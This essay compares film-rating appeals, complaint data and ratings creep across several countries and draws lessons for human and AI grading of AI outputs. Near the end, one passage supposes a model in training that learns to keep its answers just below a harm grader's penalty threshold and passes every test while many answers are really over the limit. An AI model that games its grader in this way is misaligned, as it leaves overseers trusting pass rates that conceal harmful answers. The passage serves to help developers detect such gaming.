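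CARA rates about 500 to 600 films a year and usually sees fewer than five appeals. The MPAA's *Appeals Board Upholds R Rating for The Reliant* (2019) gave figures of 800 to 900 films and fewer than a dozen appeals, so appeals were already rare. Many distributors probably prefer to cut the film and resubmit it, as the distributor of *The King's Speech* did. A producer can also ask CARA's chair for advice before submitting the finished film, but under the Motion Picture Association's rules the appeals board will not consider that advice, even if it led the producer to expect a PG-13 and the film received an R.

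Australia has a separate Classification Review Board, whose fees cover only part of its costs. Melon Farmers (2018), a site that campaigns against censorship, reported on the Review Board's handling of *Bumblebee*, a science-fiction film for families. The distributor wanted a PG and cut the film to get it, but the Classification Board still gave it an M. A three-member panel of the Review Board then unanimously chose PG. According to the Australian Classification Board, Tasmania has reserved the right to reclassify films for itself, so a local decision can differ from the national one, as in Britain.

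Mulder and colleagues explain that anyone in the Netherlands can complain about a classification. NICAM's staff check whether the coder applied the Kijkwijzer rules correctly. If the coder made a mistake, they can ask the company to correct the rating or the broadcast time within three working days, or send the case to a complaints committee. The committee issues a warning for a company's first upheld complaint in five years. For the next, it issues a fine, usually between €250 and €1,000. People interviewed for the evaluation called these sanctions soft. The losing side can go to an appeals committee, which hears one to three cases a year. Between 2016 and 2018 it overturned three rulings and upheld two.

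Members of the Dutch committees must be independent of the industry, although the industry's representatives on NICAM's governing board appoint them. The larger restriction is that they can consider mistakes in the coding but not objections to the questionnaire. For example, a parent can get a rating changed by showing that the coder overlooked a severed hand, but if she argues that the questionnaire is wrong about severed hands, NICAM will explain its criteria but not change the rating.

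### The R18 case

In Britain, an appeal can challenge the rule as well as its application. The most important example concerned R18 videos, which only the country's 80 or so licensed sex shops could sell. The BBFC's published guidelines allowed real sex in these videos but no clear sight of penetration or masturbation.

The board had already wavered over this rule, according to the England and Wales High Court's *R v Video Appeals Committee Of British Board Of Film Classification* (2000). In 1996 a Home Office minister told the board that its strictness had created a flourishing black market. The next year the board allowed more explicit videos as a trial, but it went back to the old rule when the police, customs and the Home Office worried that courts would find such videos obscene. In 1998 the Video Appeals Committee decided that one explicit video, *Makin' Whoopee!*, was not obscene, and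 the board passed a few similar ones in breach of its own guidelines. Robin Duval, who became director in January 1999, stopped issuing R18 certificates while he reviewed the rule. He decided to keep it, and refused to pass a group of videos from two companies without cuts.

The companies appealed. By then the board's case rested mainly on harm to children. The law required the board to have "special regard" to any harm a video might cause to potential viewers, including children who were not supposed to see it. Duval argued that some children would find R18 videos at home, and that sex shown without affection or responsibility could damage an adolescent's development. He conceded that no research existed in this area. A child psychiatrist with 22 years' experience testified that she had no doubt some children would suffer serious trauma, and described a child whom such videos had badly harmed.

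The five members who heard the appeal were a former senior prosecutor, a child psychiatrist, a lawyer and two novelists. They agreed with the board that explicit videos could harm children who saw them. But they thought children seldom saw them, and they had no evidence of how many would suffer harm or how badly. They also accepted that society does not generally keep things from adults just because a child might get hold of them. By four votes to one, they found the risk insignificant "on present evidence" and gave the videos an R18 certificate without cuts.

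The BBFC took its own appeals committee to the High Court. It argued that the board should refuse a video until somebody can say how many children it would harm, and how seriously. David Pannick, representing one of the companies, replied that it would be strange if the board could pass a video with a known risk when other considerations outweighed it, but had to refuse one whose risk was only speculative.

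Mr Justice Hooper ruled against the board in May 2000. He thought its cautious approach might be perfectly reasonable, but the law did not make it the only reasonable one. "Special regard" meant giving harm particular weight alongside other factors. The committee had said both that nobody could put a figure on the number of child viewers and that the percentage was very small. He saw some inconsistency in this but let the decision stand, because a reasonable committee could have reached it.

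The board therefore lost for two different reasons. The committee had considered the whole case afresh and found too little evidence of widespread harm. The court asked only whether the committee had misread the law or made a decision that no reasonable body could have made. It did not find that the videos were harmless, or that the committee's decision was better than the board's.

The ruling changed the standard for the whole category. The BBC reported that the BBFC would not appeal, would pass the videos, and would consider similar ones for R18. The home secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that the judgment concerned him and that he would consult on further ways to protect children (Hansard, 2000).

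Spot checks would not have had this effect, because Duval had applied the published rule correctly and a colleague checking his decisions against it would have found nothing wrong. The companies could overturn the rule because the committee was free to ask whether the rule itself was justified well enough.

That freedom does not guarantee a clear answer. The BBFC later refused to classify *Manhunt 2*, a violent video game, and the committee overruled it. The board went to court again, and this time it won. The case was about whether the law required actual harm or only potential harm, according to *R (British Board of Film Classification) v Video Appeals Committee*, a summary from the barristers' chambers 5RB. The committee then reconsidered the game and overruled the board a second time, and the BBFC gave way, ending a dispute that few companies could have paid for.

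Committee members used to hear witnesses and lawyers in person, but now they meet online and decide from written arguments. This saves distributors money but makes weak evidence harder to expose. The Reprobate objects to the change because Pannick's cross-examination of the board's expert seemed to decide the R18 case. The members also come from the panel that advises the BBFC on children's viewing, and The Reprobate considers experts on children an odd choice for disputes about films for adults.

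### What complaints miss

A board can easily mistake a small number of complaints for a small number of errors. These are the Dutch figures from Mulder and colleagues:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 5,285 | 5,764 | 6,113 | 8,092 |
| Complaints about classifications | 276 | 212 | 197 | 251 |
| Classifications changed after complaints | 30 | 28 | 14 | 29 |
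| Complaints about video on demand | 0 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

NICAM's own spot checks in 2018 found that 7% to 14% of ratings were wrong, depending on the medium. Applied to all 8,092 classifications, those rates imply roughly 570 to 1,130 wrong ratings. Complaints led to 29 changes, so they caught about 3% to 5% of the mistakes. The evaluation nevertheless treats the low rate of changes, never above 0.57% a year, as a good sign, and credits the accessible complaints procedure with detecting incorrect classifications.

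This is a rough estimate, because the sample sizes are unknown and "wrong" means only that a rating differed from NICAM's reference classification. Some complaints may also have been about titles from earlier years. But even if the true error rate were only 2%, there would have been about 160 wrong ratings, and complaints would have corrected fewer than one in five.

Complaints were also not an especially efficient way to find mistakes. NICAM changed about one classification for every nine complaints, which is close to the rate at which it would have found errors by checking titles at random. This comparison may slightly understate how well complaints worked, because several people may have complained about the same title. Still, random checks have the advantage of also finding ratings that are too strict and mistakes in programmes that few people watch.

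In 2015 a third of the video-on-demand ratings that NICAM checked were wrong, its worst result for any medium in those four years, yet it received no complaints about them. Fewer people used these services then, but a regulator who looked only at complaints would have concluded that video on demand was the only part of the system without problems.

Most people who disagree with a rating do not complain. In a 2017 survey, only 60% of Dutch parents said they often or always agreed with the age recommendations, yet NICAM received just 197 complaints that year. Many of the parents who agreed less often may have accepted that the ratings were correct under the rules but judged their own child differently. Others may not have thought a complaint worth the trouble.

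### Who bothers to appeal

Distributors have a strong reason to appeal against a rating that is too strict and almost none to appeal against one that is too lenient, because a higher rating usually means a smaller audience. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reports that a film rated NC-17 generally could not advertise on American television before 10 p.m., and that some cinemas were reluctant to show it. An appeal to raise a film's rating from 12A to 15 would cost the distributor £2,500 and probably reduce the film's audience.

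Suppose a board gives 100 wrong ratings in a year, 50 too strict and 50 too lenient. Distributors appeal against half of the strict ones and win every time. That leaves 25 ratings that are too strict and 50 that are too lenient. The board's ratings are now more accurate, with 75 mistakes instead of 100, but they have become biased towards leniency.

The effect grows if the board learns from its appeals. An examiner who has seen several 15s reduced to 12A, and never a 12A raised to 15, may start giving doubtful films a 12A to avoid an appeal. The successful appeals over mud wrestling, the R18 videos, *Manhunt 2* and *Bumblebee* all went in the distributor's favour, and nobody was in a position to appeal for a stricter decision. All of those decisions may have been right, so they do not prove that the boards became too lenient.

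Complaints from the public create some pressure for stricter ratings, since parents are probably more likely to complain about a film that frightened their child than about one their child was needlessly kept from seeing. British councils can raise or lower a rating. In the 1930s, London and Manchester kept children out of *Frankenstein* after the national board had passed it, and Hull later lowered a rating. The BBFC has also run a free appeals procedure, open to any consumer, for content on mobile networks, according to its archived page *Appeals and Complaints*.

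Pressure from distributors and pressure from parents don't necessarily cancel out. Distributors know the procedure and can hire lawyers, while parents mostly complain about what they happen to see. In 2018 Dutch viewers made 146 complaints about television and 77 about cinema films, but only seven about DVDs. A lenient rating on an obscure DVD could easily last for years.

### Outputs without a distributor

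No one appeals on behalf of an AI output. A user can complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but cannot trace the refusal to the raters' judgements that caused it.

Raters can do part of the distributor's job. If a developer tests them against reference answers, a rater who is marked wrong has a reason to object and knows the case well. A successful objection corrects the reference answer, which matters more than correcting an ordinary label because the developer tests all the other raters against the same answer. But raters will stay quiet if objecting takes unpaid time or makes them look difficult. A developer could pay them for the time they spend on any serious objection, which would avoid the problem that the £5,000 charge created for small distributors.

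The developer can also send disagreements to an expert. This works well when the dispute is about facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, but a doctor has no special authority on whether a joke about illness is disrespectful. Referral also misses any mistake that all the raters share, because it depends on somebody disagreeing.

Users can report bad answers, but their reports are biased in much the same way as a distributor's appeals. Someone who wanted an explicit story will report the refusal, while someone whose foolish business plan the model praised will probably be happy with the answer. If the model helps a man write threatening messages to his former girlfriend, she is the one with reason to complain, but she was not part of the conversation and may not know a model was involved.

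Developers therefore need to review some judgements that nobody has disputed. They could draw a random sample and have one reviewer argue that each label is too strict, another argue that it is too lenient, and a third decide. This would produce an estimate of the error rate, which user reports alone cannot provide, however many there are.

### Keeping decided cases

After a panel settles a dispute, the developer can save the request, the answer, the verdict and the reasons in a collection called a case repository. Raters and AI graders can then look up the most similar cases before judging a new one, much as lawyers use precedents.

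Suppose the guidelines require answers about medicines to be "suitably cautious". In one saved case, a nurse asked for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the panel approved a plain answer because the figure is on the packet. In another, the user had just mentioned wanting to die, and the panel rejected the same answer. Now a student asks about an overdose for a scene in a novel. This resembles the first case because the student shows no sign of distress, and the second because the question is about harm. The precedents don't settle the matter, but by comparing them the panel can see that it has to decide how cautious an answer about harm should be when the user shows no distress. Its reasons can then guide the next grader.

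The Reprobate complains that the Video Appeals Committee refused to consider what the BBFC had allowed in other films, on the grounds that it was judging only the one before it. That prevents a distributor from showing that the board has treated two similar films differently. But following precedent can also keep a bad rule in place. Before 2000, years of BBFC decisions would have supported cutting the R18 videos, and a committee that felt bound by them could not have changed the standard.

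For the same reason, an AI developer needs a way to overrule old cases. It should also record which cases each rater or grader relied on. If a panel later decides that a precedent was wrong, the developer can then find the judgements that followed it, have people reconsider them, and retrain the model. Without that record, the developer could correct the repository, but the model would still reflect the old decision.

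A repository also reflects the bias of whoever brings the disputes. If most of its cases began with users objecting to refusals, it will contain many examples of excessive caution and few of excessive leniency, and a grader that consults it may conclude that caution is usually a mistake. Adding cases from the random reviews would help correct this.

Even with precedents, graders still have to interpret the wording of the guidelines, and lawyers have conventions for that too. One is to read a general term in light of the specific terms listed before it. If a guideline forbids help with "guns, explosives and other weapons", this convention suggests that it does not cover sharpening a kitchen knife. Graders who use the same convention should interpret guidelines more consistently, although a convention can also produce a result the guideline's author did not want.

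The R18 judgment depended on the meaning of "special regard" to harm, a phrase that could easily appear in an AI guideline. One grader may reject any answer with a possible risk, as the BBFC wanted to do, while another weighs the risk against the answer's benefits, as the committee did. A developer can prevent that dispute by stating in the guideline which reading it intends.

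## Noticing when the standard drifts

Appeals and spot checks can find ratings that do not fit a board's standard, but they are bad at showing that the standard has moved. If all the examiners become slightly more tolerant of gunfights every year, they will still agree with each other. A colleague who checks their work will find nothing wrong, because they will have become more tolerant too.

Drift is an unplanned change in how people apply guidelines. Critics have long accused the American board of ratings creep, in which films with the same rating contain stronger content over time. They worry most about PG-13, which the board introduced in 1984 after complaints about *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film in which a villain tears out a man's heart. Unlike an R rating, a PG-13 only cautions parents, so a child of any age can buy a ticket.

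### Four studies of ratings creep

*Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (Thompson and Yokota, 2004) compared the ratings of films released from 1992 to 2003 with scores from two independent guides for parents. The comparison covered 1,906 films, according to Esensten in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. One guide, Kids-in-Mind, scores each film for violence, sex and profanity. The other, Screen It!, covers 15 kinds of content, but only from mid-1996. The guides' scores correlated well. Films with a given rating scored higher over time. Violence and sex increased in PG films, sex and profanity in R films, and all three in PG-13 films. Thompson and Yokota concluded that the board had become less strict.

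Ron Leone and colleagues recorded every incident of violence, sex, nudity, bad language and substance abuse in 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006. Only violence rose significantly, according to Newswise's *New Research Reveals PG-13 Movies are Becoming More Violent*. This is good evidence that violence increased, but weak evidence that the other categories stayed level. If the researchers took 15 films from each year, they could easily have missed a moderate rise in swearing.

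Nalkur and colleagues used a much larger sample, 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*. They coded how explicit the violence and sex were in each film, and they too found ratings creep only for violence. The board increasingly gave a PG-13 to films that would once have received an R, and the films that still got an R became more violent. The board did not loosen its standard for sex, and only R films had more explicit sex than films from before the ratings began.

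Brad Bushman, Daniel Romer and colleagues then studied gun violence in a 2013 article for *Pediatrics*. They divided 945 films, half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, into five-minute segments. According to Coyle, in *Study: PG-13 gun violence rivals that of R movies*, the average PG-13 film had one segment with gun violence in 1985 and more than three in recent years. By 2012 PG-13 films had overtaken R films in gun violence. Bushman said in Ohio State University's *Gun Use in PG-13 Movies Has More than Tripled Since 1985* (2013) that there had been no such surge in films with other ratings.

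The size of the increase is less certain than the headline suggests. In *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, the same researchers later wrote that gun violence had "more than doubled". The 1985 figure also rests on very few films. According to HealthDay's *PG-13 Movies Show More Gun Violence Than R-Rated Films*, about 30% of the top 30 films in 1985–87 were rated PG-13, or about nine a year. If the coders watched half of them, the 1985 figure comes from four or five films, and adding or removing one war film would change it noticeably.

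The studies disagree about sex and swearing, probably in part because they used different films and measures. All four found that PG-13 films had become more violent. That finding is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't establish whether the board's standard had moved.

### What a rising average leaves open

Suppose a board gives a PG-13 to films that score 4, 5 or 6 for violence on a ten-point scale, and an R to anything higher. One year it gives three films a PG-13, one at each score, so their average is 5. Twenty years later the studios have learned that action sells, and the three PG-13 films score 5, 6 and 6. The average has risen to 5.7, but the board is applying the same standard.

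A board that moves its boundary can raise the average violence score in both categories without any film becoming more violent. If PG-13 films score 4, 5 and 6 and R films score 7, 8 and 9, the averages are 5 and 8. If the board rates the mildest R film PG-13 instead, the averages rise to 5.5 and 8.5. Nalkur and colleagues found stronger films in both categories, much as in this example. But both averages would also rise if film-makers put more violence into all their films, and Nalkur and colleagues also found that films in general had become more explicit since the ratings began.

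Samples of top-grossing films also depend on what audiences paid to see. According to Deseret News' *In 2024, family-friendly movies provided a boost at the box office* (2024), five of that year's ten biggest films so far were PG, including *Inside Out 2* and *Wicked*. In 2013, six of the top ten were PG-13. Comparing the two years' hits would measure the popularity of cartoons and musicals as well as the board's behaviour.

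Comparing individual films instead of averages creates other problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (2013) points out that *The Terminator* (1984) got an R and a more violent sequel got a PG-13. Thompson's examples were weaker. She noted that *The Santa Clause* (1994) was a PG, while its more violent 2002 sequel was a G. In *Ratings Creep?*, the film critic Steven Greydanus replied that the sequel's violence was slapstick, whereas in the original Santa falls off a roof and apparently dies. The original also had mild swearing and some risqué jokes that the sequel lacked. A board that considers more than violence could rate the two films that way without changing its standard.

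Greydanus also doubted the guides that supplied the scores. The writers at Screen It! had told readers that they recorded religious profanity more carefully than when they started. If a guide misses half the swearing in its first year and a tenth of it in its last, its scores will rise even if the films stay the same. Scores can also understate an increase in violence if guide writers, who watch as many violent films as the examiners do, have become used to it. The researchers who coded five-minute segments for gunfire faced less of this risk, because a shot that hits someone is easy to recognise in any decade.

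Some ratings have moved the other way. *Big* and *Eight Men Out*, both from 1988, contain the f-word but were rated PG, which Greydanus thinks could never happen now. *The Goonies* (1985) got a PG with a drug reference. *Adventures in Babysitting* (1987) used the f-word twice and got a PG-13, which undermines a 2002 complaint that the board had only just started to allow a second use. These films fit quite well with the claim that the board has become more lenient about violence and stricter about language and drugs, but not with the claim that it has become more lenient about everything.

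The rise in gun violence in PG-13 films may have stopped. Romer and colleagues extended their study to 2015 and looked for a stall or a reversal, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films*. Romer said the trend "continues unabated". But W24's *How much gun violence do your kids see in movies* (2017) describes the level in PG-13 films as steady since 2012. Both can be true if PG-13 films still had more gun violence than R films but their own level had stopped rising. The extension added only three years of data, which is too little to establish much either way.

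The most ambitious newer study does not settle this, because it covers what film-makers produced, not how the board rated it. Babak Fotouhi and colleagues searched the dialogue of 166,534 films from 1970 to 2020 for murderous verbs. They counted "She killed X" but not questions, denials or passive constructions, and ignored shooting and stabbing, according to the Computational Social Science Lab. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* reports a rise over the half-century, so even a board whose standard never changed would have faced more violent films in 2020 than in 1970.

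### Five possible causes

**Examiners get used to what they watch.** In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Romer and colleagues showed 1,000 American parents six short scenes from popular films, in random order, and asked how old a child should be to see each film. The average answer fell from 16.9 years after the first violent scene to 13.9 after the last, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex, roughly the difference between an R and a PG-13 rating. Freedman, in *Does repeated media exposure desensitize parents to violence and sex*, adds that violent scenes had the same effect whether or not sexual ones came before them.

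Parents may become more accepting of film violence without becoming less upset by it. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four 90-second clips of gun violence with the blood and suffering edited out. Some saw characters whose violence seemed justified, as in *Taken*, and others saw less justified shootings, as in *Training Day*. Parents became more upset as the clips went on. Yet those who saw the justified violence also came to think it more justified, and became more willing to let their own child watch. Romer and colleagues conclude that the parents had come to see the violence as normal. A board that checked whether its examiners still found violence distressing would therefore learn little about whether they still judged it the same way.

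Neither experiment tested professional examiners or showed how long the effect lasts. Examiners who judge whole films against written criteria may well resist it better than parents who see a minute and a half of gunfire. But examiners also watch far more than six clips, which could strengthen the effect.

**Examiners compare a film with the last few they saw.** A fist fight looks mild after a week of war films and brutal after a week of cartoons. This can shift a rating in either direction, whereas getting used to violence only makes examiners more lenient. Doctors have a similar problem with medical images. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, describes persistent effects of how common disease was in an earlier set of images.

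**How broadly people apply a category depends on how common its examples are.** Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants whose mix stayed the same did not change their judgements. The same shift occurred when people looked for threatening faces and when they judged whether 240 research proposals were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

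Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift, and neither did telling them to be consistent or paying them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed, and people became less willing to call a dot blue.

If this holds for films, examiners will become more lenient about content that is becoming common and stricter about content that is becoming rare. That could explain why the American board seems to have become more lenient about violence but stricter about drug references in family films, since drug references stand out more when few films have them. But the board may also have decided to be stricter about drugs.

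The effect sometimes reverses. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that radiologists and others who search for targets tend to miss more of them when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites evidence that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each answer if it was right. Film examiners rarely get such feedback, because nobody can tell them the true rating.

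**Producers aim just below a threshold.** In 2012, the Los Angeles Times' *PG-13* reported that executives were insisting that films avoid an R, even in genres such as horror, where an R had been usual. According to HealthDay, PG-13 films rose from about 30% of the top 30 in the mid-1980s to more than half in 2013–15, while R films fell from 40% to 23%. A critic in National Catholic Register's *Hollywood 'Ratings Creep' Gets Creepy* argued that studios made fewer R films because earlier reforms had made the rating more costly, by stopping studios from advertising R films to children and making cinemas stricter about admitting them.

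Producers have also tried to push films over a threshold into a stricter rating. Den of Geek's *How Hollywood Caught The PG-13 Bug* recalls that studios in the early 1980s avoided a G because even young children looked down on it, so a producer with a harmless film had a reason to add a swear word to get a PG.

**The public changes its mind.** Jack Valenti, who created the American ratings, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had the same standards in every decade. Joan Graves defended the ratings similarly in Coyle (2013), *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system*. She agreed that films had become more violent, but said the board was in line with parents and the system was never static. Since the board's job is to predict what parents would choose, it ought to change its ratings when parents change their minds. This justification doesn't apply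 to Dutch coders, who are supposed to judge harm.

The evidence that the board's ratings match parents' views is mixed. In the 2018 experiment, even a fairly relaxed parent, aged 40 with a 14-year-old and familiar with the film, thought justified gun violence suitable from about 15. In the Motion Picture Association's November 2025 survey of 1,502 parents, 85% said every film they had seen in the past year was rated appropriately. Of the 220 who disagreed, 72% thought a rating too soft and 12% too harsh, so only about one parent in ten complained of leniency. If the association repeats the question every few years, a growing excess of "too soft" over "too harsh" complaints would be a warning that the board is becoming more lenient than parents want.

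Even that check has a weakness, because parents learn what a PG-13 film is like from the films that the board has already rated PG-13. If examiners slowly become more lenient, parents will see stronger PG-13 films and may get used to them, as they did in the 2014 experiment. The board can then survey parents and correctly find that they approve, but its own ratings would have helped to change their opinion.

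### Rating old films again

The most direct way to look for drift is to give today's examiners a mix of old and new films to rate, without telling them the old films' original ratings. Since the old films have not changed, any difference in their ratings must come from something else. Old items that judges unknowingly judge a second time are called anchor items. None of the four studies of ratings creep used them. *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?* comes closer, since it used one survey to score pages from many years of LEGO catalogues, but it studied the toys rather than the people rating them.

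The test separates some of the causes, and other evidence can separate the rest:

| Cause | An old film's rating today | Evidence that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners are used to strong content | Lower | Examiners back from a long break are stricter than their colleagues |
| They compare it with recent films | Lower or higher | The rating depends on what the examiner watched that week |
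| Strong content has become common | Lower | The shift stops when the board keeps the mix of films constant |
| Producers aim below the threshold | Unchanged | New films bunch just under the boundary |
| The public has changed its mind | Lower or higher | Parents shown the same film over the years change their answers too |

Examiners are never perfectly consistent, so a few changed ratings don't show that the standard has moved. Suppose a board picks 50 old PG-13 films and 50 old R films, all about equally close to the boundary, and has its current examiners rate them. If the standard has not moved, about as many films should go up as down. If 20 of the R films now get a PG-13 and only five of the PG-13 films get an R, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is about 1 in 250.

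The board must test old films from both sides of the boundary. If it tested only old R films, nearly every inconsistency would show up as a lower rating, and the board would appear to find ratings creep even if its standard hadn't changed.

Hiding a film's age is harder than hiding its rating. The cars, hairstyles and picture quality reveal it, and an examiner may make allowances for a 1985 film or recognise it from childhood. It helps to use obscure films or more recent ones, such as a film from two years ago. But a board that only compares neighbouring years could miss a very slow drift, so it should also keep some anchor films for decades.

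Re-releases look like a natural version of this test. According to Greydanus, the American board raised Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* from G to PG, and *Psycho* from the equivalent of a PG to an R. British ratings have moved in both directions. *Alien* was an adults-only X in 1979 and is now a 15, while *Mary Poppins* went from U to PG for a cinema re-release in 2024 because of a racial slur. These cases show that a board now treats the same content differently, and that ratings don't always get softer.

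Resubmitted films can't show how common rating changes are, because distributors choose which films to resubmit and have an obvious reason to choose those whose ratings might fall. The examiners usually know the film and its old rating. The board may also have rewritten its guidelines in the meantime, in which case the change reflects a decision rather than drift. New categories can also change who may see a film, even if examiners have become no more tolerant. When Britain introduced the 12A in August 2002, *Spider-Man* returned to cinemas and children under 12 could see it with an adult.

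### Drift in judging AI outputs

People who grade AI outputs often change their criteria as they go, which researchers call criteria drift. A developer who wants concise answers might grade 40 outputs on that basis, then notice that several of the shortest left out an important warning and start marking short answers down. Her new criterion may be better, and she could hardly have thought of it before reading the outputs. But the first 40 labels still reflect the old one, and a reward model trained on all her labels will learn from both. If she writes the change into the guidelines and regrades those 40 outputs, she has revised the standard deliberately, and all her labels reflect the new criterion.

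Successful training can also cause drift. A developer trains a model to stop insulting people, so raters see fewer and fewer insults. The findings of Levari and colleagues suggest that the raters may then start to call merely curt answers insulting. Here is how that could look in a sample of 1,000 outputs:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting answers, all flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Curt answers | 200 | 200 |
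| Share of curt answers flagged | 10% | 50% |
| Total flagged | 120 | 120 |

The developer sees the same 12% in both months and concludes that the training failed, although it removed four-fifths of the insults. If she trains the model on the June labels, it will learn to avoid curt answers too, and may become excessively polite in every reply.

Anchor items would reveal this drift. If raters flagged 10% of a set of stored curt answers in January and flag half of the same answers in June, the increase comes from the raters rather than the model. AI developers can run this check more easily than film boards, since a rater who has read thousands of short answers is unlikely to remember one from January, and the text doesn't show its age the way hairstyles in a film do. A developer could also try to prevent the drift by adding enough old insulting answers to keep the share of insults constant.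 Participants in the dot experiment who saw a constant mix did not drift. However, that experiment did not test raters over several months, and the developer would have to pay people to read insults it already has labels for.

An AI grader's standard should hold steady over time, as long as the developer keeps the same model and gives it each output separately. The standard is more likely to change suddenly, when someone replaces the model. Even a more capable grader may apply "excessive" differently, so outputs that used to pass may fail under the same guidelines. If the developer rents the grader from another company, that company may decide when to replace the model.

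A developer should therefore run the old and new graders on the same stored outputs before switching, and look at the changes in each direction. Suppose both graders flag 10% of 1,000 outputs. If they flag the same 100, little has changed. If only 40 are the same, 60 outputs have gone from bad to acceptable and another 60 have gone the other way, even though the overall rate is still 10%. Film boards can't bring back the examiners of 1985 to rate this year's films, but a developer who keeps a copy of an old grader can run it on new outputs whenever she likes.

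Even if a grader's standard is perfectly stable, training can teach a model to stay just below the threshold. Suppose a grader scores outputs for harm from 0 to 1, and the developer penalises only those above 0.5. If bolder answers are also more useful, training will push the model towards answers that score 0.49, which earn the most reward without a penalty. A studio has to guess where the board will draw the line and gets only a few attempts per film, while a model in training gets thousands, each with a score.

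Answers scored just under the limit are risky because graders make mistakes. If the limit is 0.5 and the grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer scored at 0.3 has about a 2% chance of really being over the limit, and an answer scored at 0.49 has a 46% chance. A model could therefore keep passing every test while nearly half of its answers scored closest to the limit were really over it.

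Developers who track only the pass rate will not see this, just as a board would not see it by counting its PG-13s. They can detect it by checking whether scores are clustering just under the threshold. A penalty that grows steadily with the harm score removes the sudden jump at the threshold, but it also penalises mildly risky answers that the old threshold allowed. Developers then have to decide how much usefulness justifies a small risk, which a single cut-off had let them avoid.

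## Consulting the public and revising the standard

Besides watching for drift, a board can deliberately change its standard by consulting the public and rewriting its guidelines. The BBFC does this every four to five years. Australia's government has consulted the public repeatedly, but its film guidelines still date from 2012.

### The British consultations

The BBFC consulted 12,000 people during 2023 for its current guidelines, more than ever before. Its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* lists an online survey, focus groups, film screenings, and parties where teenagers watched films with their friends. Participants discussed scenes of sexual violence in an online community, which was meant to make it easier to talk openly. The Market Research Society's *BBFC's 2024 guidelines research* puts the number surveyed at over 11,000, so probably fewer than a thousand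 people took part only in the more detailed exercises.

The researchers used 33 feature films and about 150 clips. As David Austin, the board's chief executive, explains in *Changing with the times* (2024), they were most interested in content on the border between two categories. They asked people which rating they would give it and why. The answers led the board to move several thresholds:

| Content | Change in the 2024 guidelines |
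|---|---|
| Borderline violence that is intense, sadistic or distressing | Stricter in every category |
| Sex scenes that are long, detailed or rough | Stricter between 12A and 15 |
| Sexual or misogynistic terms, such as "bitch" | Stricter, with some words moving from PG to 12A |
| Incidental cannabis use | More lenient at 12A |
| Solvent misuse | More lenient |
| Some sex references, especially comic ones | More lenient between 15 and 18 |

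Opinion had moved in both directions, so a survey that only asked whether ratings should be stricter could have missed half of these changes. Greater concern about a subject doesn't always call for a stricter threshold. Suicide and self-harm had become the public's second biggest concern, but people broadly supported the way the board already classified them. The board also took expert advice before it relaxed its policy on solvents.

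BBFC's *Classification Guidelines public consultation 2019* (2019) describes the previous round, which consisted of 10,091 interviews and 32 focus groups. Members of each group watched three or four whole films at home, then discussed clips that the board had mostly chosen because it had found them hard to rate. They also read the guidelines and disliked the vague wording, with one mother asking, "You've got moderate, what is moderate?"

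In the interviews, 92% of adult film viewers agreed with the ratings of films they had seen from a list of 62. This probably makes the board look somewhat better than it is. Viewers were agreeing or disagreeing with an existing rating, which is easier than choosing one. The figure also leaves out those who didn't feel able to comment, on average about one in five.

### Australia's panels and proposals

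In 2015, Australian researchers recruited panels of 19 to 21 people in Sydney, Launceston and Darwin. According to the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Community Standards and Media Content Research with the general public* (2017), each panel spent a weekend watching extracts from 40 to 60 films and games, and played two games in pairs. The members recorded how each item affected them and who should be able to see it, then discussed it in smaller groups. The 2,021 adults who took a follow-up survey in 2016 chose a suitable audience for content based on written descriptions.

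Both studies largely supported the existing guidelines. But some parents on the panels found the PG category too broad to be useful, and many people suggested 16 as a better threshold than 15.

Further research in 2023 covered parents, young people, adult gamers, First Nations people and people from other cultural and language backgrounds. The Department of Infrastructure's *Latest research on classification community standards* reports that they had become more accepting of some swearing but less accepting of discriminatory language. In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán's *Audience Perspectives* (2025) reports that parents had become more worried about strong language as well. A board that borrowed another country's findings to save money could therefore move its swearing threshold the wrong way.

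The 2025 review produced 22 proposals, including a PG13 category, raising MA15+ to MA16+, icons for sensitive content, and an advisory council of community members. The Australian Government reports that 802 adults and 218 children took part in the survey that September. However, its account of the survey covers only nine of the proposals, and the text doesn't include the number of people who supported each one. According to that account, almost nine in ten people wanted an independent panel to classify content, but the review proposes that companies classify their own content by default.

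The government then sought public comment on the proposals from 23 March to 18 May 2026, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*. In its submission, the Classification Board (2026) supported seven of them outright and five in principle, and opposed the other ten. It rejected MA16+ and the advisory council, and would accept PG13 only if industry and the community overwhelmingly wanted it. One reason it gave was that a new category or age limit would also require changes to neighbouring categories. By early December 2026 the government had apparently not announced a decision.

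### Descriptions, clips and discussion

A survey of 2,021 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but a panel of 20 is much less reliable. If 60% of Australians would restrict a scene to people over 15, a randomly chosen panel of 20 would lack a majority for that restriction about a quarter of the time.

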